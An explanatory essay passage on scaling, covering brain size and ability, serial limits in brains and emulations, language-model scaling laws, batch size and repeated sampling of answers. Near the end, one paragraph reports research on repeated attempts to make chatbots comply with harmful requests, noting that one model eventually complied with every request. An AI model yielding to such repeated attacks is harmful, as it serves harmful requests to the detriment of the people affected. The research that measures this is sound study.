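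*Scaling laws vs individual differences*, a blog post discussed at length on an online forum, tries to explain why people seem to differ greatly in ability when their brains differ little in size. Artificial neural networks improve only slowly as their number of parameters grows, and if brains behave the same way, small differences in size should hardly matter. The post suggests that many slightly harmful mutations may make some brains noisier than others without changing their size, which would hurt long chains of thought most. A commenter compares people to neural networks trained with slightly different settings on computers that each make their own arithmetic errors. In this comparison, size would explain little of the difference between networks, although it would still matter in a controlled experiment.

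The post mentions a second explanation, that the differences between people are smaller than they look. Test designers leave out questions that everyone or no one can answer, because those do not distinguish between test-takers. The tests therefore cover only a narrow band of tasks on which people differ.

### The shape of the return

None of this evidence can show whether ability grows linearly or logarithmically with the number of neurons. An IQ score gives a person's rank. Test publishers convert raw results so that the scores of a reference population follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If everyone's ability doubled, the mean would still be 100 after rescaling. A score of 130 means that about 2% of the population do better, not that the person has 30% more ability than someone who scores 100.

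Even a perfect scale for measuring ability would not show whether ability grows linearly or logarithmically with brain size, because people's brains are too similar in size. Suppose that having a brain 10% larger than average raises a person's score by 3.6 points. If the relation is linear, a brain twice the average size would add 36 points. If it is logarithmic, it would add 26. But for brains within 20% of the average size, which includes about 95% of people, the two predictions differ by at most about 1.2 points, while scores among people with the same brain size have a standard deviation of almost 15.

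Comparisons between species cover a wide enough range, but they have no common scale. A percentage score on a self-control task has to level off near 100, and two species that always choose wrongly both score zero, even if their abilities differ. Only monkeys and apes beat chance on the cup task, which could equally reflect a threshold or a gradual improvement that the task detects only past a certain level.

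Herculano-Houzel argued in 2009 that cognitive ability should rise exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, possibly with a threshold at some critical point. A threefold increase might then matter more between gorillas and people than between two small monkeys. She presented no measurements of ability to support this. The number of possible firing patterns does grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but that doesn't imply that ability does. The number of possible states of a computer's memory also grows exponentially with its size, yet doubling the memory available to Held and Karp's method for the travelling salesman problem lets it handle only about one more city.

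The enormous gap between what people and apes can do is not evidence of a threshold in the brain either. Much of what a person can do comes from knowledge that earlier people discovered and passed on. A slightly better ability to learn from others could have led to writing and mathematics over thousands of generations, while brains stayed about the same size. So there may be a threshold in culture even if individual ability rises smoothly with the number of neurons.

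### A hundred steps in half a second

A brain is an extreme case of slow parallel hardware. A neuron takes around 5 milliseconds to collect signals from other neurons, fire, and pass its own signal on. A modern processor can carry out more than ten million clock cycles in that time. But people can recognise a face, or decide that a sentence makes no sense, in about half a second, which is only long enough for about a hundred neurons to fire one after another.

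The computer scientist Jerome Feldman used this argument in the 1980s to rule out many theories of how the brain works. A face recognition program that needed thousands of steps in a row could not be the brain's method, however well it worked on a computer. The brain's method is only about a hundred steps deep, so its power must come from the enormous amount of work done at each step.

The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. If each carries about one signal per second, the brain handles about 50 trillion signals during a half-second judgement. By Brent's theorem, a billion processors that each handled one signal per step would take at most 50,100 steps. Only 100 of these come from the depth, the longest chain of dependent steps, so that chain hardly slows the computation.

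The argument limits only the number of neurons in a chain, and each neuron may do more than one simple operation. A neuron's branches can combine signals locally before they reach the cell body, so the true depth of the computation may be several times the length of the chain. Even then, the brain's computation would be very shallow compared with that of most computer programs.

A mathematician who works on a proof for an hour has time for about 700,000 neural steps in a row, and most of her ideas depend on earlier ones. Extra neurons might make each idea better, but she would still have to work through the ideas in order. She would need faster neurons to get through them sooner.

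### The costs of a larger brain

Larger brains need more wiring. If every neuron were connected to every other, doubling the neurons would quadruple the connections. Real brains avoid this by connecting most neurons to only a small number of others, mostly nearby, but the long-distance wiring still takes up a lot of room. In the elephant that Herculano-Houzel and colleagues examined, white matter, which consists mainly of long-distance nerve fibres, made up nearly half the mass of the cerebral cortex.

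Doubling a brain's volume also makes it about 26% longer in each direction, so signals travelling at the same speed take about 26% longer to cross it. Typical long fibres in the cortex carry signals at around 10 metres per second, so crossing 15 centimetres takes about 15 milliseconds, or three steps out of the hundred. Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but they take up more space, which makes the brain larger.

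Birds may benefit from the reverse effect. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) discusses an experiment in which birds did as well as much larger-brained primates on a self-control task. Among the birds, overall brain size still predicted scores. One possible reason the birds did well is that densely packed neurons can exchange signals faster.

Third, extra neurons need energy, so an animal must find more food to support them. The human brain is about 2% of body mass but uses about a fifth of the body's resting energy. If every neuron uses the same amount of energy, doubling their number would raise the body's resting needs by about 20%. Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells* reports that a brown bear's cortex is about ten times the size of a cat's but has about the same number of neurons, roughly 250 million. A golden retriever's cortex has 623 million. Herculano-Houzel suspects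 that large predators cannot catch enough food to support more neurons, though the article gives no direct test of this.

### Speeding up an emulated brain

A whole brain emulation would be a program that copies the activity of a particular person's neurons closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the steps towards building one in a 2008 report, *Whole Brain Emulation*, and the economist Robin Hanson imagined a society of such minds in *The Age of Em* (2016). An emulation would not have to run at the speed of real neurons, and its owner could try to make it think faster by adding processors, using parallel hardware to gain serial speed.

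The hundred-step argument suggests that adding processors to a brain emulation would work well at first. Suppose the program simulates the brain one millisecond at a time. At 100 trillion signals per second, about 100 billion signals arrive in each simulated millisecond, and hardly any of them depend on another from the same millisecond, so processors can handle them in parallel. Doubling the number of processors cuts the time for each step roughly in half, so the emulated person thinks about twice as fast, and the total compute per thought stays the same.

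Communication delay limits how fast a brain emulation can run. A signal takes about 15 milliseconds to cross a real brain, so an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed has to deliver it within 15 microseconds. If the processors fill a 100-metre hall, a message needs half a microsecond to cross it, which limits the emulation to about 30,000 times human speed. If switches and software raise the delay to 10 microseconds, the limit falls to 1,500. These figures assume that the simulated neurons are arranged roughly as they are in the brain. If neurons that exchange signals within a millisecond end up at opposite ends of the hall, the half-microsecond crossing alone limits the emulation to about 2,000 times human speed.

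Adding processors also makes the hall longer. Suppose the hardware for human speed fits in a room 10 metres long, and floor area grows in proportion to the number of processors. At 100 times human speed, the hall is 100 metres long, and signals still have plenty of time to cross it. At about 4,500 times human speed, the hall is roughly 670 metres long, and a light signal takes 3.4 microseconds to cross it, which is all the time available. Adding more processors would then slow the emulation down, because the hall would get longer. Smaller or more tightly stacked chips would raise this limit, and so would a layout in which distant processors exchanged less data, but both become harder as the machine gets hotter and more crowded.

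A commenter on *Scaling laws vs individual differences* argues that a human-level AI running at 1,000 times human speed could produce the research of the year 3000 within a year, at least for theoretical work. The post's author replies that it might perform more like 1,000 people than like one person from the future. That underrates serial speed, because the AI could also follow a chain of thought that 1,000 people could not divide among themselves, just as one fast processor can run a sequential task that many slow ones cannot share. It would, however, have only one person's memory.

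The author's stronger objection is that Amdahl's law applies to research as well as to computers, and much of research is waiting for experiments. If experiments take 10% of a project's time and cannot go faster, thinking 1,000 times as fast makes the whole project only 9.9 times as fast.

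## Training larger language models

Researchers can run controlled experiments on language models that they cannot run on brains. They train the same design many times with different numbers of parameters, different amounts of text, or both. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

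The usual score for a language model is its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 6 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 400, and a loss of 3 means about 1 in 20.

### Two laws for the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell along a power law in the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the training compute C, as long as the other quantities were not holding it back:

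loss ∝ N^−0.076, loss ∝ D^−0.095, loss ∝ C^−0.050

Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 0.95, doubling the data by 0.94, and doubling the compute by 0.97. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters, so C is about 6ND. A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between a larger model and more text, and Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of it should go to the larger model. With ten times the compute, the model should grow about fivefold and the data only about twofold.

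Developers followed this advice for two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both learned from only about 300 billion tokens. Then Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the parts of the text that no model could predict, such as which of two equally good words a writer chose. The second term shrinks as the model gains parameters, and the third shrinks as it sees more data. Under this formula, parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, each roughly as the square root of compute.

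Part of the disagreement came from how Kaplan's team estimated the results of short training runs. Training programs normally make smaller adjustments towards the end. The team measured the loss partway through long runs, before this reduction was complete, which made training on less data look less effective than it is. They also used much smaller models than Hoffmann's team. Another difference, described in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), is that Kaplan's team left out the parameters that store the vocabulary, while Hoffmann's team counted all parameters. In the smallest model that Kaplan's team plotted, the vocabulary table is about 16 times as large as the rest of the model.

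Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On a large set of exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On another collection of 62 tasks, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four. Some test material may have been in Chinchilla's larger training set, and this compares only two models, but the gap is wide, and the smaller model also takes less compute to run.

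The constants in the published formula were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, and its constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had 20. The corrected constants imply about 20:

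loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

This formula shows why doubling the parameters alone lowers the loss less than doubling both the parameters and the data. The table starts from Chinchilla and lists how far the loss is above the floor of 1.82.

| Change from Chinchilla | Compute | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.157 |
| Twice the parameters | 2 | 0.139 |
| Four times the parameters | 4 | 0.126 |
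| Twice the parameters and twice the data | 4 | 0.122 |
| 1,024 times the parameters | 1,024 | 0.083 |
| 32 times the parameters and 32 times the data | 1,024 | 0.046 |

Doubling a model's parameters removes 11% of its excess loss, and doubling both its parameters and its training data removes 22%. Doubling both takes twice as much compute, enough to quadruple the parameters instead, and it lowers the loss only slightly more than quadrupling would. But the gap is large after ten doublings. If only the parameters grow, the excess loss can never fall below 0.075, because that part comes from the limited amount of training text.

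### Halving the loss

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used the 2020 scaling law to argue that the returns to compute are extremely poor. If the loss is proportional to 1/C^0.05, where C is compute, halving it requires C^0.05 to double, so C has to grow by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. The published chart shows the loss falling from 6 to 3 over a similar increase in compute, from 10^−7 to 10^−1 of the chart's unit.

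By Ord's figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Under Kaplan's law, 70 times the compute lowers the loss by only 19%, yet users saw an obvious improvement each time.

The factor of a million depends on how accuracy is measured. Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. But the loss is a logarithm, so cutting it from 6 to 3 makes the model about 20 times as likely to predict the right token.

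The floor on the loss changes the calculation more. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97, and no amount of compute could bring it below 1.82, so it cannot be halved. The part above the floor can be halved with about 50 times the compute if parameters and data grow together. Ord points out that the Chinchilla results bend away from a power law and takes this as a sign of even worse returns. But part of the bend reflects the floor, which comes from unpredictability in the text rather than a shortcoming of the model.

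Researchers do not know exactly where the floor is, though. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of their estimate at 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's distance from the floor. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) fitted a related formula to different training runs and got a floor near zero. He notes that this conflicts with the fact that language is partly random. The factor of 50 is therefore much less certain than the calculation suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* advises treating such laws as local descriptions of the data, since the slope can differ between ranges.

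### From loss to ability

Nobody buys a model for its loss. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, model the average accuracy on a task as an S-curve of the loss:

accuracy = c / (1 + e^(k(loss − m)))

Here c is the highest accuracy the task allows, m is the loss at which the model reaches half of it, and k sets how steep the curve is. While the loss is high, lowering it hardly changes the accuracy. Around m the accuracy climbs quickly, and then it levels off. Roberts and colleagues fitted this curve to models with fewer than a billion parameters on eight simple tasks.

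Scores on recent AI tests often look similar when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Suppose a test goes from 10% to 90% correct over a tenfold increase in compute, which is roughly typical. The odds of a correct answer then rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, so they grow as compute to the power 1.9. If one model gets 1% of the questions right, a model trained with 70 times the compute would get 97% right. Someone who tested only those two models would see an ability appear suddenly, even though the loss fell by only 19%, but training ten models of intermediate size would reveal a smooth curve.

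Gradual improvement on each step can produce a much larger improvement on a task with many steps. If a task has ten steps and every step has to be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task correctly 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time.

Real thresholds may still exist, and the 2024 experiments described earlier are evidence for some. But an S-curve also starts with a long flat stretch, so the two can look alike in noisy data.

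As the loss nears its floor, each further drop might also make many more tasks solvable than the one before, according to *Scaling laws vs individual differences*. If the number of solvable tasks grew exponentially as the loss fell, that could cancel out the diminishing returns, and solvable tasks could grow in proportion to the number of parameters. The post offers this only as a possibility, with no count of tasks to support it.

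### More compute and better algorithms

Models also improve because developers find better ways to train them. Researchers combine this progress with the growth in computing power in a measure called effective compute, which is the compute a model would have needed with an older method to reach the same result. Ord cites estimates by Epoch AI that training compute has grown about fourfold a year and that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. By these estimates, effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, and algorithms account for roughly 40% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

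Chinchilla is an example of a better method. By the corrected formula, a model with balanced parameters and data would match Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute. The new rule was therefore equivalent to one doubling of hardware, and finding it took only experiments. Most improvements are smaller. *Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon training method needs 10% to 15% fewer tokens than the standard method, AdamW, to reach the same loss, which is equivalent to about a fifth of a doubling of hardware.

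Ord argues that such gains do not improve the scaling itself. If a new algorithm needs a third of the compute, the loss still falls as compute to the power 0.05, and halving it again still takes a million times as much compute. That is true of a one-off improvement, but algorithms that keep improving by a constant factor each year add a steady number of effective doublings of compute, just as new data centres do.

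These estimates can be used to relate Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities to compute. Twelvefold annual growth in effective compute is about 3.6 doublings a year, so the index's recent rise of 14 points a year is about 4 points per doubling, a logarithmic return. Using the earlier estimate that 5 points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, the same data also imply that the horizon grows as effective compute to the power 0.8, which is close to proportional. Both results are rough, because the twelvefold figure comes mostly from years before reasoning models, whose developers also spend heavily on later stages of training.

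Those later stages explain how a model can improve on its predecessor with less compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier, although GPT-5 is more capable by most measures. OpenAI seems to have started from a smaller model and used more compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI does not publish its training compute, so the estimate could be wrong. If it is right, training compute can be a poor guide to which model is more capable, even for two models from the same company in the same year.

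### Fifty IQ points for ten times the compute

An informal 2026 estimate, posted in an online discussion, converts effective compute into IQ points. AI scores on a test typically rise from 10% to 90% correct with about a tenfold increase in effective compute. On a typical IQ question, a person with a 90% chance of answering correctly has an IQ about 50 points higher than a person with a 10% chance, although the gap varies by question from 25 points to more than 70. Equating the two ranges gives about 50 IQ points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, or 15 for each doubling. The author considers anything from 25 to 100 points per tenfold increase plausible.

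One objection is that the range for AI tests depends on the test writers, who mix easy and hard questions and set the difficulty so that models do not reach full marks too soon. Scores take longer to rise from 10% to 90% on a test with a wider mix, whatever the models are like. IQ researchers measure single questions, so the two ranges do not measure the same thing.

A direct test gives a lower figure. On IQ-style questions that a tester kept off the internet, the best AI score rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. Effective compute grew at least tenfold a year, so the gain was less than 20 points per tenfold increase. The author replies that AI systems find some IQ questions much easier than people do and others much harder, which spreads their progress over a longer period and makes it look slower. If so, no single IQ describes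 such a system well.

Another commenter objected that small models trained to imitate larger ones do not seem as far behind them as the estimate predicts. The estimate also implies that two people 50 IQ points apart differ tenfold in effective compute, which again raises the question of how people with similar-sized brains can differ so much.

The biggest problem is the IQ scale. Scores are only ranks, and above about 145 there are too few people to calibrate them. The calculation implies that going from 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases, but nobody has defined what an IQ of 1,000 would be. The author later conceded that the comparison with IQ was unjustified, because most IQ tests are designed to produce a bell curve. This concession doesn't affect the logarithmic form, which rests on the S-curves of the AI tests and not on the IQ scale.

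### Whether logarithmic returns are a bad bargain

Ord objects that resources have to grow exponentially for quality to grow steadily. Computer scientists usually take that as a sign that the problem is intractable or the method is close to trying every answer in turn. He calls the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". People who build large models, including Altman in the essay discussed at the start, answer that a model's value can rise much faster than its score. Ord accepts that this is possible.

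Under Kaplan's law, doubling the compute raises Ord's measure of accuracy by 3.5%, so returns are proportional to spending only if value doubles with every 3.5% gain. Value might rise that steeply for jobs with several steps. With odds of success that grow as compute to the power 1.9, one doubling raises a model's success rate on a single step from 50% to 79%, and on a job with five such steps from 3% to 31%. A customer might pay far more than twice as much for the better model.

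The model soon succeeds at that job nearly every time, and after that another doubling adds almost nothing. Value therefore keeps pace with spending only if the model keeps becoming capable of new and more valuable jobs. That depends on how the value of work is distributed across levels of difficulty, which scaling laws do not measure. A firm's rising revenue is not enough to show this either, since revenue also grows when more people start using the same model.

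The cost side is more favourable to developers than the training bill suggests. They train a model once and can then run any number of copies. Under the balanced rule, four times the training compute gives a model with twice the parameters, so each answer costs only about twice as much. (Developers who plan to draw many answers from a model do better with a smaller model and more data than the rule recommends, according to Roberts and colleagues.)

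Ord gives two more reasons why laboratories might continue. The eventual prize could be very large, perhaps more than half of all human labour, and a company might reach it before its money ran out. AI systems might also become good enough to find better algorithms themselves. These reasons justify the spending only if laboratories get that far before they reach some other limit, such as the supply of text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens, over 150 times what Chinchilla used.

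The poor returns are also specific to current methods. People learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model is trained on, so a method with much better returns probably exists. Ord notes that if someone found one, the data centres to run it would already exist.

### Larger batches instead of more steps

Part of training has to be serial. The program reads a batch of tokens, works out how each parameter should change to lower the loss on them, averages the results and updates the model. The next update starts from the new parameters, so it can't begin until the previous one finishes. Within a batch, though, different processors can handle different pieces of text at the same time. Batch size therefore measures how much of the work is parallel, and the number of updates, or steps, measures the length of the serial part.

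A developer can shorten the chain of steps by making each batch larger. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the best direction, as a small opinion poll does, so the program can take only small steps. A larger batch gives a better estimate, which allows larger and therefore fewer steps. Eventually the estimate is nearly exact, and reading more text before each step wastes computing power.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. To reach a given loss, training needs at least S_min steps, however large the batch, and at least E_min examples, however small the batch. The critical batch size is B_crit = E_min/S_min. With a batch of size B,

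steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

examples = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

| Batch size, as a multiple of B_crit | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Examples, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 1/4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 17 |

Raising the batch size from an eighth to a quarter of the critical size nearly halves the number of training steps and uses about 11% more compute. Raising it from 4 to 16 times the critical size removes 15% of the steps and more than triples the compute.

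The formula for the number of training steps is Amdahl's law with a serial share of 1/(1 + B_crit), where B_crit is the critical batch size. If the critical batch is a million tokens, the serial share is about one in a million, which is why training can use so many processors. Processors beyond the critical batch size still work at full speed, but on averages that are already accurate enough, whereas processors beyond Amdahl's limit sit idle.

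McCandlish and colleagues could predict the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten from the noise in the estimates, across eight kinds of task. It ranged from tens of thousands of examples for recognising images to millions for a program that played the video game Dota 2. Shallue, Lee and Antognini (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, trained 168,160 models on 35 combinations of task, model and training method and also found extremely large differences in the largest useful batch. Some earlier researchers had reported that large batches produce worse models. Shallue and colleagues found no evidence of this and traced most of the disagreement to how carefully each team had adjusted its training settings for each batch size.

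Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's critical batch size doubles with every 13% fall in its loss. Under their rule for dividing compute, a thousand times as much would train a model about 155 times as large, with batches about 5 times as large. Training would take only 23% more steps, so nearly all the extra work could run in parallel.

Later research supports a weaker version of this. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data and hardly at all on the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the 2024 paper's formula, 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For 10.4 billion training tokens, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 1.2 million. That agrees fairly well with an experiment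 in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), which trained on the same amount of text with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The loss varied by no more than 0.001 for batches of up to a million tokens and was within 0.004 at 2 million. The largest batch needed about 5,000 steps, compared with about 40,000 for the smallest.

Schaipp's formula has separate terms in the loss for the batch size and the number of steps. It implies that the best batch size for a given number of tokens is proportional to that number to the power 0.57, so doubling the data calls for batches 1.5 times as large and 1.35 times as many steps. Under the balanced rule, a thousand times the compute means about 32 times the data, so the number of steps grows about 4.5-fold. That is much more than Kaplan's 23% but far less than the thousandfold growth in work. Training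 is therefore like Gustafson's simulations, where the job grows much faster than its serial part.

Better methods can further reduce the number of training steps that must run one after another. According to *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), the critical batch size is close to zero when training starts, rises quickly and then levels off. Starting with small batches and enlarging them during training produced a one-billion-parameter model in 43% fewer steps, with slightly better loss. The Muon method also reduces the number of tokens needed, and this reduction holds or grows as batches get larger.

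The model's layers form a second chain, because each one uses the output of the one before. Chinchilla has 80 layers, and every update passes through them forwards to make predictions and backwards to work out the adjustments to the parameters. Training took between 600,000 and 700,000 updates, with batches of 1.5 to 3 million tokens, so about 100 million layer computations had to run one after another. If each took a millisecond, training would have taken at least about 28 hours, however many processors were used.

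Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated when these two chains would start to matter in a three-month training run on the hardware of the time. Processors would begin to lose time waiting for data at about 10^28 operations, some 500 times Ord's figure for GPT-4, and a run of more than about 10^31 operations would be impossible. Both limits come from a simplified model of training rather than an experiment, and the lower one depends heavily on the speed of the connections between chips. Faster connections might allow runs about a hundred times as large. Beyond that, developers would need larger batches, or wider models with fewer layers.

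Using fewer layers might hurt a model's performance surprisingly little. Kaplan and colleagues found that a wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of about the same size. By their scaling law, slightly less than one doubling of compute would make up a 3% difference, and the 6-layer model has only one eighth as many layers to run in sequence. Those models had about 1.5 billion parameters, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that cutting layers may be quite difficult at the scale where developers would need it.

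## Drawing many answers in parallel from one model

A developer can also use extra compute after training, each time the model answers a question. The simplest way is to ask the same question many times. A language model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it calculates, so two runs on one question usually produce different text and sometimes different answers. The developer draws N answers and then needs a way to choose one. She can run tests if the answers are programs, or take a majority vote if they are numbers. She can also use a judge, usually a language model, that reads the answers and picks one.

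No answer depends on another, so the work grows in proportion to the number of answers, N, while the depth stays that of a single answer. A thousand accelerators can draw a thousand answers in the time the longest one takes, which makes this one of the easiest jobs to run on parallel hardware. A single accelerator that is a thousand times as fast still has an advantage because it can check each answer before drawing the next and stop at the first right one. If one answer in a hundred is right, it stops after 100 draws on average, while the thousand accelerators draw all 1,000.

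### The chance that at least one answer is right

Let p be the chance that a single answer is right. The chance that N independent answers are all wrong is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so

chance that at least one is right = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each answer has a 1% chance of being right, the chance of getting at least one right answer is 9.6% with ten draws, 63% with 100, and 99.996% with 1,000. Ten draws give almost ten times the chance of one draw, because a batch that small rarely contains two right answers. A batch of 100 contains one right answer on average, but some batches contain two or three, and 37% contain none. After several hundred draws, more draws add very little.

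The chance that every answer fails halves with every 69 extra answers, so the odds of at least one success grow exponentially. They are even at 69 answers, 3 to 1 at 138 and about 23,000 to 1 at 1,000. The same process therefore looks proportional, saturating or exponential, depending on the range of answers and the scale used to measure success.

### Easy and hard problems together

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from small open models, on school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one answer was right. For Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, coverage of the programming problems rose from 0.02% with one answer to 7.1% with 10,000. If each answer had the same 0.02% chance of being right on every problem,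 expected coverage with 10,000 answers would be 86%. A few problems must therefore have been much easier for the model than a 0.02% chance implies, and most much harder.

Coverage often rose in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the number of answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs from GitHub, a larger model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250, an average gain of about 5 percentage points each time the number of attempts doubled.

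The table shows how the curve depends on the mix of problem difficulty. In the second column, every problem has a 1% chance of being solved by each answer. In the third, the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. In the last, they range from 0.001% to 100%, with as many problems between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%.

| Answers drawn | All problems at 1% | Spread evenly from 0 to 100% | Spread evenly over five powers of ten |
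|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 91% | 25% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 45% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 65% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99.99% | 84% |

In the third column, the share of unsolved problems is 1/(N + 1), so it roughly halves each time N doubles, which is a power law. In the last column, each tenfold increase in N brings another group of problems within reach and adds about 20 points. This logarithmic return lasts until the hardest group is solved.

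Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when the average becomes a power law. They confirmed on 128 mathematics problems that the failures on each problem fall exponentially, in line with the formula. The average over problems follows a power law only if enough problems have success rates close to zero. For failures to fall as N^−b, the number of problems with success rate p must vary as p^(b−1) near zero. If b is one half, for example, halving the failures takes four times as many answers. At large N nearly all the easy problems are solved, so the curve describes only the hardest ones.

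They also checked the theory on attempts to make chatbots comply with harmful requests, where an attacker can keep trying. One model, Llama 3 8B, complied with every request within the number of attempts allowed. There was no group of very hard cases, and the attack's failure rate fell faster than any power law, as the theory predicts.

A developer who draws 100 answers can't tell a problem the model solves once in a thousand tries from one it will never solve. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the success rates they can measure and use it to estimate the rest. On artificial data, this method predicted the exponent with about a tenth of the error of the usual method.

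Some problems have such low success rates because a model tends to approach a question in the same few ways. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that answers stay concentrated in a few clusters of similar reasoning even as more are drawn. The draws are still independent and the formula still holds, but p is tiny if the model almost never tries the right approach.

### Picking the right answer

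Coverage is useful only if there is a way to pick out the right answer. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of answers from 100 to 10,000 on a set of competition mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They tried selecting an answer by majority vote, by the scores of a separate model, and by a vote weighted by those scores. With the same increase in answers, the method that improved most went from choosing correctly on 40.5% of problems to 41.4%.

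Majority voting stops improving once there are enough draws to show which answer the model gives most often. If the right answer comes up 30% of the time and the most common wrong one 20%, a vote among thousands of draws is almost always right. If the two percentages are swapped, the vote is almost always wrong.

A developer can use tests to find one right program among thousands, but only if the tests reject nearly all the wrong ones. Suppose 1% of programs are right and the tests also pass 1% of the wrong ones. About half of the accepted programs are then wrong, however many the developer draws. If the tests pass only 0.1% of the wrong ones, 91% of the accepted programs are right. Tests can also reject correct programs. Of 122 contest problems that Brown and colleagues checked, 35 had supposedly correct solutions that failed the contest's own tests.

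A judge might do better than a vote, since it can read the reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with right answers to school mathematics problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, even on problems that the model rarely solved. But small models are poor at recognising such solutions. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) drew eight answers per question from the same model, then either took a vote or asked the model to pick one. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, voting beat picking by 8.0 points on one set of 150 mathematics questions and by 11.3 on another. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gaps were 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be chance. When Mirzaei asked the smallest model whether its own answers were right, it labelled them all correct.

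Mirzaei also found that none of seven other methods, such as debates between copies of a model and rounds of self-criticism, reliably beat plain majority voting at the same number of tokens. The models were very small by current standards, and their judging improved with size, so the result is weak evidence about the largest models.

### The best of many when quality varies

Essays, plans and designs are not simply right or wrong. For these, the developer wants to know how good the best of N answers will be. Suppose the judge is perfect and always finds it. Let X be the quality of a single answer and M(t) the average of e^(tX), for some positive number t. Then

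e^(t × average best) ≤ average of e^(t × best) ≤ N × M(t)

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. The second holds because the largest of N positive numbers is never larger than their sum. Taking logarithms gives

average best ≤ (ln N + ln M(t)) / t

If M(t), the average of e^(tX) for an answer of quality X, is finite for some positive t, the average quality of the best of N answers grows at most logarithmically with N. For normally distributed quality, measured in standard deviations above the average, M(t) is e^(t²/2). Setting t to √(2 ln N) then gives the tightest bound, √(2 ln N), which grows more slowly than a logarithm. The actual average is about 1.5 standard deviations for the best of 10 answers, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million.

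The bound fails when quality has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an answer better than x falls more slowly than exponentially as x grows, because M(t) is then infinite for every positive t. If that chance falls as 1/x², the quality of the best of N answers grows roughly as the square root of N, so four times as many draws make the best answer about twice as good. Ideas for new products or research projects may be like this, since a few are worth thousands of times as much as the typical one.

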